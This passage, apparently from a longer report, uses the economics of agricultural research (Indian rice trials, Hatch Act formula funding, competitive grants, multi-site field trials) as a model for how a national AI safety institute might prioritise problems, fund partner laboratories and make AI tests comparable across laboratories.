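where P is the price, Q the quantity, K the cost saving as a proportion of the price, and e the supply elasticity, the percentage by which output rises when the price farmers receive rises by 1 per cent.

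Suppose annual output is worth 1,000 million dollars, research cuts production costs by 5 per cent and the elasticity is 0.5. Farmers save 50 million dollars a year on what they already grow. Lower costs also lead them to grow 2.5 per cent more. Each additional tonne costs a little more to produce than the one before, so the extra output earns on average only half the full saving and adds about 0.6 million. The total is 50.6 million dollars a year. If the project has an even chance of success and 40 per cent of farmers would adopt the result, the expected gain falls to about 10 million. A full appraisal also discounts gains that arrive years later and subtracts the cost of the research.

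Nearly all of a project's estimated benefit comes from P × Q × K, the value of output (P × Q) multiplied by the expected cost saving (K). Anyone can look up the value of output, but the cost saving is a guess, often made by the scientist who wants the project. A careful director would ask a second person to estimate it, or check how earlier guesses turned out.

Research organisations only occasionally use formal methods to rank research problems, according to Weltagrarbericht's *Agricultural Knowledge, Science and Technology*, a chapter of an international assessment of farm research. These methods take time, and publishing a ranking means telling some colleagues that their subject came last.

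### What could replace output value in AI safety

The closest equivalent of agricultural output value is how much people use AI for a task, perhaps measured by what hospitals or banks spend on it. These figures are fairly easy to find, but allocating research money by them would favour popular uses, many of which do little damage when they fail, and would fund no work on dangers that have not yet appeared.

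Expected yearly loss, the chance of a harm multiplied by its cost, is a better substitute for P × Q in the formula. K then becomes the share of that loss the research could prevent. The small term for extra output is best left out at first, because people who trust an AI system more will use it more, which brings both more benefits and more exposure to its remaining faults.

The director of the example institute might compare three problems this way. All figures are invented, and money is in millions of dollars a year.

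| Problem | Expected loss | Share preventable | Chance of success | Share of users who adopt | Expected benefit | Cost | Benefit per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in summaries of patients' notes | 100 | 10% | 60% | 50% | 3.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Fraud with cloned voices | 400 | 5% | 40% | 50% | 4.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| AI agents that evade monitoring | 100 | 4% | 25% | 80% | 0.8 | 2.0 | 0.4 |

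The congruence rule would give research on voice fraud two-thirds of the money because voice fraud causes two-thirds of the expected loss. By benefit per dollar, research on patients' notes comes first, and research on AI agents looks like a waste of money.

That last result depends almost entirely on the assumed chance of a disaster. The expected loss of 100 million dollars assumes a disaster that would cost 100 billion dollars and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year. If the chance is 1 in 100, the benefit rises to 8 million dollars a year, or 4 dollars for every dollar spent, and the problem moves from last place to first. Experts disagree about such chances by much more than a factor of ten. By comparison, a wheat breeder's guess about cost savings might be wrong by a factor of two or three, and her director can check it against past harvests.

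So a single ranking of all three problems would be falsely precise. The institute would do better to set aside a fixed part of its budget for rare disasters, state openly that this is a judgement, and rank projects only within each part of the budget. It can still rank projects that address the same disaster, because the disaster's probability multiplies all their benefits equally and so doesn't change their order.

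### India's calls for safety projects

IndiaAI has chosen its projects by open competition within themes. It selected eight of more than 2,000 proposals in the first round, according to News On AIR's *IndiaAI Mission Selects Eight Responsible AI Projects Under Safe and Trusted AI* (2024). The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024), a written answer to parliament, lists one winner for each of eight themes. For example, the Indian Institute of Technology Jodhpur won the theme of machine unlearning, which means removing particular knowledge from a trained model. Because each theme had only one winner, the people who set the themes decided much of what would be selected before the competition began.

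The second round worked out differently. Press Information Bureau's *Opportunity for Indian Academic and R&D Institutes, Startups, Autonomous bodies & Companies* (2024) announced five themes:

- watermarking and labelling of AI-generated content
- ethical frameworks
- risk assessment and management
- stress testing
- deepfake detection

A committee picked five projects from more than 400 proposals, according to the Press Information Bureau's *IndiaAI Scales Up Safe AI Efforts with Cutting-Edge Solutions for Deepfake Detection* (2025). Three detect deepfakes, one evaluates gender bias in language models for agriculture, and one builds a tool for penetration testing, in which testers attack a system to find its weak points. The bureau listed the last two under bias mitigation and penetration testing, neither of which was an announced theme. The committee picked no projects under watermarking,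 ethical frameworks, risk assessment or stress testing.

The committee may simply have backed the best proposals, which is reasonable with a small budget. But a competition fills only the gaps that good applicants happen to choose, and someone then has to fill the rest. IndiaAI may have been doing that when it issued a separate, undated call for stress-testing tools alone.

That document, IndiaAI's *Call for Expression of Interest on Stress Testing Tool*, offers up to 1 crore rupees (somewhat more than 100,000 dollars) for one year and no computing resources. It requires working tools and excludes concept notes and benchmarks that nobody could reuse. Evaluators consider eight criteria, including innovation, local relevance of the data, collaboration and a plan for adoption. None covers the size of the harm a project would reduce or whether another group is already doing the same work. A hub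 could add both criteria with little effort.

Competitions also use up researchers' time. If each of the 400 proposals in the second round took one person a week, applicants spent roughly eight person-years to win five projects. On the same assumption, the first round took about forty person-years. An Indian rice centre that asks to host a trial only has to add its name to a list. But the competition let in outsiders such as Digital Futures Lab and Karya, the two organisations behind the gender-bias project. A closed meeting of existing partners might never have considered them.

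Judging by their titles, four of the 13 projects deal mainly with bias or fairness and three with deepfakes. None deals directly with weapons or with AI systems that escape human control, although machine unlearning can help remove dangerous knowledge. This may be the right balance for a country with very little money for safety research, since bias in Indian languages and institutions is a local problem and India can borrow much of the other research from abroad. IndiaAI has not published a comparison that would show whether it chose this balance deliberately. Once the institute exists, it could use its power to set each partner's scope to correct the balance.

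### Published research agendas

More than 100 researchers and officials met in Singapore in April 2025 and afterwards published the Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities. It divides the field into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and monitoring and controlling them once they are in use. Participants looked especially for subjects on which rival companies and countries would all gain from sharing results, such as ways of measuring risk. Britain's institute published its own agenda in May 2025. It covers misuse of AI in cyberattacks, biology and crime; risks from autonomous systems and from AI's influence on people; and research on safeguards, control and alignment.

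A new hub can start from these documents instead of spending a year on its own consultations. However, the Singapore list covers nearly every safety researcher's subject and includes no prices, deadlines or laboratory names. The rice project's table of trials and centres is much narrower and commits particular people to particular work. A hub has to turn the broad list into something like that table, and most of the disagreement will come at that stage.

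The agenda for Britain's Alignment Project helps assign the work by grouping many of its open problems by academic discipline, including complexity theory, game theory and cognitive science. Specialists who have never worked on AI safety can then see where they might contribute. Researchers still choose their own problems, as in the American multistate projects, so an unpopular problem may go unstudied.

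### Duplication and deliberate replication

A hub will eventually find two laboratories doing what looks like the same work. The overlap is wasteful if the second result adds little. In 2022 the rice project's agronomists and soil scientists were each running a trial called "Yield maximization of rice in different zones". The soil group proposed combining them and having its members collect soil data in the joint experiment. Running separate trials would have meant paying twice for much the same information. Planting the joint trial at many centres is deliberate replication, because the best treatment may vary with soil and climate.

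India's three deepfake projects are harder to judge. IIT Kharagpur works on detecting cloned voices in real time, IIT Mandi and a state forensic laboratory work on audio, video and forged signatures, and IIT Jodhpur and IIT Madras are building a system that combines several AI agents. The projects overlap, but their methods differ. India will learn which approach works best if all three groups test their tools on the same recordings, because success rates measured on different recordings can't be compared.

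Some overlap arises because different ministries do not coordinate. DRDO, the defence ministry's research organisation, published its *Expression of Interest (EoI) for Development of a Comprehensive Vulnerability Assessment Framework* (2026) in June 2026, inviting companies to develop a way of finding weaknesses in large language models. IndiaAI was already paying for a penetration-testing tool for the same kind of model. The military may well need its own version, with secret tests, but it could probably share the basic software with IndiaAI.

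Funding parallel attempts at a hard problem can be worthwhile even when only one needs to succeed. Suppose a reliable detector of cloned voices would be worth $10 million, and each attempt costs $1.5 million and has a 30 per cent chance of working, independently of the others. One attempt has an expected value of $3 million. A second matters only if the first fails, so it adds 21 percentage points to the chance of success, worth $2.1 million. A third adds 14.7 points, worth $1.47 million, which is slightly less than its cost, so the hub should fund two. If both groups use the same method and training data, they will tend to fail together, and the second attempt may not be worth its cost either.

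### A procedure for the example institute

The example institute could adopt the Indian meeting format and correct some of its faults. Rice researchers meet once a year because the main crop has one season. AI models change faster, so the 12 partners and the hub might meet every six months. Before each meeting, the hub would circulate a list of problems with rough estimates of the benefit of solving each, and partners would ask for the ones they want, as Indian centres do. If no partner asked for an important problem, the hub would offer better terms or assign it to its own staff.

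Every project would end after a year unless somebody from a laboratory not involved in it argued for continuing. Colleagues would find this uncomfortable, but it would remove the advantage that existing projects have when the people running them decide their future. The institute could also reserve 2.4 million dollars, a tenth of the partners' money, for an open competition, so that people outside the 12 laboratories can propose problems that nobody at the meeting thought of. A two-page first application would save most unsuccessful applicants a week's work.

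## Paying the partner laboratories

How a hub pays a laboratory for its share of the work affects what the laboratory does. If the laboratory receives the same sum every year, it can hire permanent staff and begin a ten-year project. If it has to compete for its money, it will probably employ people on short contracts and choose problems that reviewers like. American state experiment stations have relied on both kinds of funding since the 1970s, and economists have tried to work out which benefits farmers more.

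### The Hatch Act formula

The Hatch Act is the standard example of formula funding, which institutions receive every year under a fixed rule, without anyone judging proposals. The United States now calls it capacity funding. Each state first receives what it got in 1955. The U.S. Code divides anything Congress adds above that level as follows:

- 20 per cent in equal shares
- at least 52 per cent by population, half of it according to each state's share of the country's rural population and half according to its share of the farm population
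- at least 25 per cent for joint research on problems that concern more than one state
- 3 per cent for federal administration

Suppose Congress adds 100 million dollars, and one of the 50 states has 2 per cent of the rural population and 4 per cent of the farm population. The state receives 0.4 million dollars as its equal share, 0.52 million for its rural population and 1.04 million for its farm population, or 1.96 million before any money for joint research. The station's director cannot raise this sum by writing a better proposal, and has no control over how many farmers live in the state. A hub that designs its own formula should look for measures that its partners likewise cannot influence. If it paid partners for each test they published, they would soon produce many small tests.

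The state must match every federal dollar with a dollar of non-federal money. If this state provided only $1.5 million, the Department of Agriculture would withhold the remaining $0.46 million and share it among states that had met the matching requirement. Another rule discourages states from replacing their own money with federal money. If a state spends less on its station because its federal allotment has risen, the department cuts the next year's allotment by the amount of the reduction.

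The stations also have to account for the money. NIFA, which distributes it, must approve a plan of work before it pays (Federal Register, 2018). It set a deadline of 1 June 2026 for plans for the 2027 fiscal year, and of 1 May for reports on the main achievements of 2025. A state may carry unspent money into the next year, but loses whatever is left at the end of that year, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 7, §361g*, a summary of the law. These checks show that a station has a plan and has spent its money, but they provide little evidence of the quality of its work, except in the joint research, which goes through scientific peer review.

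### How large a match should be

The economic argument for matching rests on spillovers. If a share s of the benefits goes to other states, the home state should pay only 1 − s of the cost, so for each state dollar the federal government should add

s ÷ (1 − s).

Schweikhardt (1993), in *Structural Change in Higher Education*, used an estimate by Evenson, Waggoner and Ruttan that 33 to 66 per cent of the benefits of state agricultural research cross state borders. That implies a federal contribution of 50 cents to 2 dollars for each state dollar. The actual contribution through formula funds fell from 37 cents per state dollar in 1971 to 17 cents in 1990.

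A match also stops working as an incentive once a state has spent enough to collect its full allotment, because further state spending brings no more federal money. Most states were well past that point by the 1970s, as Bredahl, Bryant and Ruttan (1979) noted in *Behavior and Productivity Implications of Institutional and Project Funding of Research*.

IndiaAI asks its partners to meet at least half of a project's cost. By this formula, a half share would suit research in which the partner keeps half the benefits. A university that tests chatbots for rural clinics might keep only a tenth, mostly as publications and trained students, so the hub should pay 9 dollars for each dollar from the university. Asking for half will tend to attract rich universities, and projects they would have done anyway. A rule against cutting existing spending, like the American one, would probably help a hub more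 than a large cash match.

### Special grants, competitive grants and contracts

Formula funds were once the stations' main federal income. The National Research Council's *Colleges of Agriculture at the Land Grant Universities* (1995) shows how quickly other funding caught up. The table gives shares of the federal research money that the main state stations received.

| Kind of money | Who chooses the research | 1972 | 1992 |
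|---|---|---|---|
| Formula funds | Station directors and their scientists | 62% | 33% |
| Special grants | Congress, which names the project and the institution | 3% | 14% |
| Agriculture department's competitive grants | Panels of scientists | none | 10% |
| Other federal money, such as contracts and research agreements | The agency that pays | 34% | 42% |

Special grants, or earmarks, grew for a reason that would apply in any network funded by politicians. Congress has to divide an increase in formula funding among all the states, as Schweikhardt points out, so a single state does better by lobbying for its own project. In 1992 these grants provided a quarter of the research money at Vermont's station. An AI safety hub that reports to a minister can expect some of its partners to lobby for their own projects too.

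Competitive grants are concentrated in fewer states than formula funds are. In *Competitive Grants and the Funding of Agricultural Research in the U.S.*, Day Rubenstein, Heisey and colleagues (2000) found that the top four states received 16 per cent of formula funds in 1997 and 30 per cent of competitive grants. With equal shares, four states would have received 8 per cent. States won more if they had large farm sectors and many scientists with doctorates. A biology department's ranking helped only if it was among the top 20 or 30 in the country.

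### The case for competition

Two reports persuaded many people in Washington that the stations needed competition. The National Academy of Sciences published the Pound report in 1972, and the Rockefeller Foundation published the Winrock report ten years later. According to Day Rubenstein and colleagues, both argued that agricultural research had become too applied and had lost touch with the latest work in biology. Both recommended more peer review and more competition for money. The Winrock report went further and called for a shift from formula funds to competitive grants, with an emphasis on basic biology and biotechnology. It assumed that local work on particular crops would not produce the breakthroughs needed to keep farm productivity rising.

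Competition can also bring in people whom a formula leaves out. In reports from the 1970s, the National Research Council recommended that the department fund scientists at universities that received no Hatch funds. India's calls for safety projects brought in outsiders this way.

Station leaders had broadly supported the idea of the grants but assumed they would be new money. The department began its programme in 1978 with 15 million dollars. According to Bredahl and colleagues, the president's next budget proposed giving it another 15 million and cutting Hatch funds by about 11 million. Congress restored the Hatch funds and left the grants at 15 million. Presidents have proposed similar trades several times since.

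### Huffman and Evenson's comparison

The best-known attempt to settle the argument with data is by Huffman and Evenson (2006), in *Do Formula or Competitive Grant Funds Have Greater Impacts on State Agricultural Productivity?* They used yearly figures for 48 states from 1970 to 1999. Their measure of success was total factor productivity, the amount farms produce from a given quantity of land, labour, machinery and materials together. In simplified form, their model is

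ln TFP = a + (b + c₁F + c₂F² + d₁G + d₂G²) × ln R + other terms.

R is the state's research capital, a weighted sum of 35 years of public spending on productivity research. The weight on spending is zero for the first two years, rises over the next seven, stays constant for six and declines over the last twenty. F is the share of the station's budget that came from formula funds and state appropriations, and G is the share from federal grants and contracts. The other terms cover research in neighbouring states with similar climates and soils, extension, private patents, region and a time trend. Because F and G multiply ln R, the model allows the effect of a dollar of research to vary with its source.

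With the time trend included, 10 per cent more research capital raised productivity by about 1.4 per cent. Huffman and Evenson calculated that an extra dollar of public research earned a real return of 49 per cent a year, or 62 per cent without the trend. These figures cover public agricultural research as a whole, without separating formula from grant money.

The share of funding from grants and contracts had a clearly negative coefficient, −0.43. The coefficient for the share from formula and state money was −0.10, with a margin of error that included zero. Both are relative to the remaining funding, which was mostly industry money and sales of farm products. So formula money did less badly than grants, but the model does not show that it is especially productive. Huffman and Evenson concluded that moving money from formula funds to competitive grants would lower productivity. They think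 local directors do better because they know their own scientists and have a reputation to keep with the state's farmers.

The article overstates the size of the effect. It reports that one more percentage point of grant money lowers productivity by 4.3 per cent, but the shares are measured from 0 to 1, so the coefficient implies 0.43 per cent. It also estimates that productivity would fall by 7.6 per cent if a tenth of a station's budget moved from formula funds to grants. That figure is based on only about two of the ten percentage points reaching the station as grants, although the stated overhead rate of 20 per cent would leave eight. With eight points and the article's estimated coefficients, the fall is about 2.5 per cent.

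Even 2.5 per cent looks too large, because in the same model losing a tenth of a state's research capital would lower productivity by only about 1.5 per cent. On these estimates, turning the money into grants would do more harm than losing it. This could be true if grants draw scientists away from local problems that the state was paying them to study, as Huffman and Evenson suggest. More likely, the grant share partly reflects other differences between states that the model leaves out.

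### Problems with the comparison

The Hatch formula is a good starting point for a fair test, because Congress assigned the money by population and not by how well a state's farms were doing. But Huffman and Evenson's model adds formula funds (23 per cent of the average station's budget) to state appropriations (52 per cent). Legislatures in prosperous farm states can afford to spend more on research, so productive farming may have led to higher state funding. If so, the model would overstate how much the funding raised productivity. The model allows for lasting differences between seven regions but not between individual states, so the problem remains.

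The grant variable is harder to defend as a measure of competition. Huffman and Evenson used funding shares from twelve years earlier, from 1958 to 1987, because research takes effect slowly. The agriculture department had no competitive programme for the first twenty of those years. In 1987, according to the National Research Council, the main stations received 23 million dollars from the department's competitive grants and 148 million from contracts, grants and agreements with other agencies. The study therefore mostly measured the effect of working for agencies such as the National Institutes of Health or the foreign aid agency, whose aims did not always include raising American farm productivity.

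Day Rubenstein and colleagues found that states with strong farming and strong universities win more grants. This selection should make grants look better in the data than they really are, but they still look worse than formula funding. That is probably the best argument for Huffman and Evenson's conclusion.

But measuring farm productivity in the home state leaves out much of what competitive grants pay for. More than a third of the production research under these grants went to basic biology not aimed at any particular crop, and the state that pays for basic research keeps only about a third of the gains. The model counts research done in neighbouring states towards a state's farm productivity, but does not separate that research by who funded it. It also leaves out any benefit to nutrition, food safety or rivers.

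A doctoral study by Marie Walsh, which Schweikhardt cites, examined what biotechnology researchers at the stations produced. Articles funded by competitive grants received about 4 citations each, compared with 1.7 for those funded by Hatch money. Hatch projects produced about four times as many bulletins, the leaflets that stations write for farmers, as projects funded by competitive grants. Each group wrote for the people who had decided its funding, and neither was clearly more productive.

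Research over the past twenty years has added little to this comparison. An earlier version of the paper, Huffman and Evenson's *New Econometric Evidence on Agricultural Total Factor Productivity Determinants* (2003), put the grant coefficient at −0.70, so the estimate shrank by more than a third when the method changed. Many critics in Washington believed that steady money under local control was wasteful, and a national institute can reasonably conclude from the comparison that it has not been. But the comparison is poor evidence that judging proposals makes research worse.

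### Who gains and who loses

The evidence on who would gain from such a shift is firmer. In the 2003 simulation, which moved about a tenth of the average station's budget from formula funds to grants, productivity rose in California, Oregon and Wisconsin and fell in the other 45 states. Huffman, Norton and colleagues (2006), in *Winners and Losers*, expected large universities outside the South to gain at the expense of small states such as New Hampshire and West Virginia. Research on local crops, such as wild rice in Minnesota, would also lose, because reviewers from elsewhere have little reason to value it. Scientists with a large multi-year grant also find it hard to switch their work when a new wheat disease appears.

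University administrators would gain from a move to competitive grants, because these pay overheads and Hatch money does not. The main competitive programme then allowed overheads of 25 per cent on top of a project's direct costs, so 80 cents of each grant dollar reached the project. The Bush administration proposed paying overheads in full, at an estimated 45 to 55 per cent, which would have left about 67 cents for the project.

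Huffman and colleagues also thought that concentrating the money in 20 strong colleges might eventually shrink the total, because members of Congress from the other states would stop voting for it. They recommended keeping both kinds of funding. They had a stake in the question, since several worked at universities with stations and a committee of station directors had helped pay for the 2006 productivity study.

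The same dispute returned in April 2026, when the White House proposed ending Hatch funding, worth more than 250 million dollars a year. The administration complained that universities spent it on "pet projects". The Breakthrough Institute's *Public Agricultural Research Is Drifting Away From Farm Productivity* found that about 60 per cent of Hatch funds support research on farm productivity, compared with about half of the money from the department's largest competitive programme, the Agriculture and Food Research Initiative. But a competitive programme for pest control with about 20 million dollars, which the White House also wanted to end, spent nearly 70 per cent of its money on productivity in 2025.

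The pest programme suggests that the wording of a call matters at least as much as whether there is a competition. A hub that wants tests of medical chatbots will get more of them by asking for them specifically than by issuing a general call for excellent safety research. As a compromise, the Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that favours high-yield farming, proposes paying formula recipients extra if they commit more of their money to national priorities, and a hub could do the same.

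### What a call for proposals costs

Applicants do most of the work in a grant competition, so it rarely appears in a funder's accounts. Schweikhardt cites one estimate that scientists spend a dollar's worth of effort for every three dollars they win, and another that writing, reviewing and reporting on grants uses up to half of all research resources. The estimates differ widely because hardly anyone records the hours spent on this work.

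Suppose the example institute advertises its open competition of 2.4 million dollars and receives 400 proposals, as many as India's second call drew. If each proposal takes 10 working days, the applicants spend 4,000 days in total, or about 18 person-years at 220 working days a year. If a researcher costs 200,000 dollars a year, writing the proposals costs 3.6 million dollars, 1.5 times the amount on offer.

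Each applicant's expected winnings are 6,000 dollars, and each proposal costs about 9,100 dollars to write. Bredahl and colleagues modelled how scientists respond to this kind of trade-off. Scientists use their institution's own money first because it takes less time to obtain. When that runs out, they apply for outside grants only if the likely gain is worth the extra hours. Some are short of money but still unwilling to apply. In the example, those who apply will tend to have spare time or a grants office to help them, and they are not necessarily the best researchers.

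The two-page first application removes most of this work. If all 400 applicants spend one day on it, and the hub invites 40 of them to spend another nine days on a full proposal, the total falls to 760 days, or about 3.5 person-years. Some of the time is well spent in either case, since writing a proposal forces people to plan and a rejected one can go to another funder, but few projects need 18 person-years of planning.

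### Current grants for AI safety research

Britain's Alignment Project takes applications in two stages. The AI Security Institute reports that more than 800 applicants sent short expressions of interest to the first round, of whom it shortlisted 101 and funded 60. According to the official grant notice, *The Alignment Project*, each shortlisted applicant worked for four weeks with a "research sponsor" who helped improve the proposal. If the first stage took each applicant two days and the second another ten, applicants spent about 12 person-years applying, compared with about 36 if everyone had gone through a single ten-day stage.

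The grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* puts the total at more than £27 million, or about £450,000 per project. Recipients can also get computing resources, as well as advice from the institute's researchers. Part of the money comes from AI companies, including £5.6 million from OpenAI.

The institute's other programmes have been smaller. Its Challenge Fund offers 50,000 to 200,000 pounds per project, according to the AI Security Institute's *Grants*. An earlier scheme for protecting critical infrastructure and other social systems from AI failures made 20 awards of up to 200,000 pounds. More than 150 outside reviewers assessed over 300 applications, according to the AI Security Institute. That is more than seven reviewers per award, and each award would pay one researcher for perhaps two years.

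In 2025, Canada's institute funded its first "catalyst" grants through CIFAR. They were worth about 100,000 Canadian dollars for a year, enough for a student or two and some computing.

The British payment terms could shut out some good applicants. Both the Challenge Fund and the Alignment Project pay monthly in arrears, after the recipient reports on its milestones. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* allows one payment in advance only in exceptional circumstances. A university can easily wait for its money, but a five-person non-profit with a grant of 480,000 pounds over a year would have to find 40,000 pounds for the first month's work before it received anything, and more if the first report needed corrections.

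All these grants pay for projects, so when one ends the group has to win another or let people go, and it may not get the chance to apply. When the British government announced the first awards in February 2026, in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, it expected a second round that summer. By August the institute's website described a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely. A researcher who had spent the spring preparing an application would have been better off with a small amount of predictable funding. AI companies are also hiring the same people at much higher salaries, and a university that can promise only one more year of employment will lose many of them.

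### Dividing the example institute's money

The example institute could use steady money to keep its partners' teams together and competition to direct part of their work. Its 24 million dollars for outside research might be divided like this:

| Use | Millions of dollars | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Core money for ten evaluation partners | 10.0 | 1 million each, for five years |
| Core money for two interpretability and theory groups | 4.0 | 2 million each, with a new competition after five years |
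| Competition among the 12 partners | 6.4 | One-year projects, renewable |
| Short contracts | 1.2 | Urgent tests, for which the hub picks the laboratory |
| Open competition | 2.4 | Anyone outside the 12 |

Core money makes up 58 per cent of the total. No American study supports that exact share, which is based on the size of team worth protecting. At 200,000 to 250,000 dollars per researcher, including computing, 1 million dollars keeps four or five people employed through a year in which the partner wins no other funding. With much less, the partner would have to dismiss people who know the local hospitals and the hub's software, and later train replacements.

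The interpretability and theory groups should have to compete for their core money because experts anywhere can judge their work. The Pound and Winrock reports were most persuasive about work of this kind. Panels are less good at judging whether a laboratory understands how nurses in one region write their notes, so core money without competition, with an outside review every few years, is probably better for that work. Five years is a long commitment in AI, so the hub should be able to reduce a partner's core money in steps after a bad review. It might offer startups only a year at a time, since a startup can close or change its business.

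The hub should also set a rule for overheads. If universities add 50 per cent to direct costs, the 6.4 million dollars for competition among partners buys about 4.3 million dollars' worth of research. A limit of 25 per cent would raise that to 5.1 million, enough for roughly four more researchers. A university might refuse a rate of zero, because some overheads cover real expenses such as electricity and laboratory space. The hub should pay the core money quarterly and in advance, which would cost it almost nothing and spare smaller partners from borrowing to meet their payrolls.

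## Making tests comparable across laboratories

A hub that pays twelve laboratories to test AI systems has to know whether a difference between two results comes from the systems or from the laboratories. Plant breeders have the same problem with fields. A variety that yields 6 tonnes per hectare in one district may outyield a 5-tonne variety in another only because its field had more rain. Breeders therefore run multi-site trials, in which many centres plant the same varieties under one protocol. Every trial includes a check, a known variety with which the others are compared.

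### One season of India's rice trials

*Guidelines for Testing Crop Varieties under the All-India Coordinated Crop Improvement Projects* (Tandon, Sharma and colleagues, 2015) sets out the official procedure for India's coordinated crop trials. To nominate a variety, a breeder sends the coordinator its pedigree, seed, and the results of earlier trials at the breeder's own station. Companies can also nominate varieties if they pay a fee and the annual meeting approves.

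The rice project then gives each entry a code number, which the centres use instead of the breeder's name for it. According to an ICAR statement published in November 2025 by PIB, the government's press bureau, the project tests more than 1,200 entries a year at 45 funded centres and more than 100 voluntary ones. Each entry goes to between 5 and 30 centres. The project's own reports give lower figures for voluntary centres, with 78 in 2020 (Indian Institute of Rice Research, *Progress Report 2020*, 2021) and 81 in 2022 (Indian Institute of Rice Research, *Annual Report 2023*, 2023).

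Each trial contains at least three checks. The national check is an old, widely grown variety, included to show how much breeders have improved on it. The zonal check is the newest variety released for the region, and the local check is whatever farmers near the site prefer. All three stay the same for at least three years. If a better variety appears in the meantime, the coordinator adds it without removing an existing check, so that each entry is compared with the same checks throughout its testing.

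The centres must also follow common rules on plot size, sowing dates, fertiliser and irrigation. A team including a breeder, an agronomist and a specialist in diseases or insects visits the sites between flowering and harvest. It checks for uneven plots, pests and bird damage, then recommends whether to accept each site's data. The team also records its own estimate of the trial's yield, which should make it harder for a centre to report a very different figure later.

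The coordinator can reject a site for sowing outside the permitted dates, for animal damage, or for irrigated yields that are far too low or implausibly high. Low yields are acceptable at sites with poor soil or no irrigation if the check varieties did reasonably well. In 2024, heavy rain kept salt stress low at one site, Vytilla, and the project left it out of a salt-tolerance comparison. Critics of gene-edited rice disputed that comparison the following year.

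An entry normally needs three years of trials, although some special trials take two. Under the general guidelines, an entry moves up after the first year if it yields 15 to 20 per cent more than the best check. It can also move up with a smaller lead, or none, if it has another valuable trait, such as resistance to a serious disease. The rice project seems to require a smaller lead, since it sought just over 5 per cent in one group of first-year trials in 2020.

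Few entries pass the first year. Of 61 entries in the 2020 initial trial of early irrigated rice, four moved up to the next stage, three of them for a single zone. In the final-stage trial of the same type, nine of 13 entries were judged promising, each for one or more named states. The project dropped one entry, although it had outyielded the check varieties in eastern India, because too many of its grains broke in milling two years running.

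A committee that includes officials, seed producers and food processors then considers the remaining varieties at the annual meeting. The scientists who led the trials answer questions but cannot vote, and a coordinator who helped to breed a variety takes no part in the decision on it. The Indian Institute of Rice Research's *New Proforma for VIC Proposal* (2024) requires the breeder to attach the results for every centre and year, or the committee will not consider the proposal. This makes it difficult to hide poor results at one site behind a good average. A separate government committee decides whether to release the variety.

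Trials have often fallen short of these rules. Tandon and colleagues complain that trials of some crops had too few sites, plots too small to measure yield properly, and no weather records. The guidelines were partly meant to bring the weaker projects up to the standard of the wheat project.

### How much error to accept

The coordinator also looks at the coefficient of variation, which is the unexplained variation between plots as a percentage of the average yield. A high figure suggests a patchy field or careless work. The guidelines advise caution about an extremely low figure too, presumably because real fields are never that uniform.

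Whether a coefficient of variation is high depends on the crop. Kumar, Pathak and Sharma, in *Upper Limit of Coefficient of Variation for Improving Efficiency*, estimated limits for India's coordinated sugarcane trials. For cane yield, the limit is about 9 per cent for a newly planted crop and 10 per cent for a ratoon, a crop that regrows from the stubble. For early varieties, the cane-yield limit ranges from about 8.5 per cent in the north-west to 10 per cent in the south. For sucrose content, the limit is only about 3 per cent. A single national limit would therefore be too strict for some measurements and too lax for others.

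Even a site that meets the limit cannot reliably detect small differences between varieties by itself. With a coefficient of variation of 9 per cent and four plots of each variety, two varieties have to differ by about 13 per cent before the difference is statistically significant. Tandon and colleagues want trials to detect differences of 5 to 10 per cent, so results from several sites have to be combined.

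### Why many sites beat many plots

Adding plots at one site is cheaper than adding sites, but it reduces only one of the four sources of error in an entry's average. The variance of that average, a measure of its uncertainty, is

GL/L + GY/Y + GLY/(L × Y) + E/(L × Y × R),

where L is the number of sites, Y the number of years and R the number of plots per site each year. GL measures how much an entry's advantage over the others changes from site to site, and GY how much it changes from year to year. GLY covers changes peculiar to one site in one year, such as a local outbreak of disease. E is the remaining variation between plots. The general fertility of a site does not appear in the formula because it affects all the entries there equally.

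Suppose the four components are 40, 20, 60 and 120. The table compares some ways of arranging the trial.

| Sites | Years | Plots per site each year | Total plots | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 12 | 12 | 130.0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 130.0 |
| 12 | 1 | 1 | 12 | 38.3 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 12 | 31.7 |

With these figures, two plots at two sites are as informative as twelve plots at one. A thousand plots at a single site would still leave a variance of about 120, because they would measure only how the entry did in that place in that year. No number of sites in one year could bring the variance below 20, since the whole country might have had an unusual season. This is a good reason to test over several years.

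Repeating an AI test on the same model in the same laboratory is like adding another plot at the same site in a field trial. Running the test in a laboratory with its own software and staff, or with a group of users who have their own language, is like adding another site. Running a test a hundred times on one computer will therefore produce a small margin of error that leaves out most of the possible sources of error, including differences between laboratories and between groups of users.

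The advantage of many sites also depends on getting their data back. In 2020 the rice coordinators received 79 per cent of the data due from funded centres and 59 per cent from voluntary ones. The pandemic may have lowered both figures, and the gap between them may partly reflect better equipment at funded centres. If only seven of the twelve single-plot sites in the table reported, roughly the voluntary rate, the variance would rise from 38.3 to 51.4. The loss would be worse if centres tended not to report trials that went badly, because the remaining results would no longer be a fair sample.

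### The international wheat nurseries

CIMMYT, the wheat and maize centre in Mexico, has even less power over the people who run its trials. Each year it sends free sets of new wheat lines, called nurseries, to breeders around the world who ask for them. The breeders plant the set beside a local variety they choose. They may use any of the lines in their own breeding or release them to farmers, and in return CIMMYT asks for data on yield, disease and growth. It combines the results and makes them available to everyone. Maredia and Byerlee's comparison of home and borrowed varieties relied on such trials.

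Tandon and colleagues write that the CGIAR's international nurseries are basically modelled on India's coordinated trials. This probably gives India too much credit for wheat, since American scientists were sending out international nurseries to study rust, a fungal disease, by about 1950. The incentives to report results also differ. Staff at an Indian centre that fails to report have to face their colleagues at the annual meeting, whereas a breeder abroad already has the seed and loses little by not reporting. Reporting from the wheat nurseries would therefore probably be closer to that of India's voluntary rice centres than to that of its funded ones.

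Free material is still an inexpensive way to attract partners, and a hub could likewise give laboratories well-made tests and software. It could improve the exchange by sending the next set only to laboratories that had reported on the last one, including any failed runs.

### How chemists measured their disagreements

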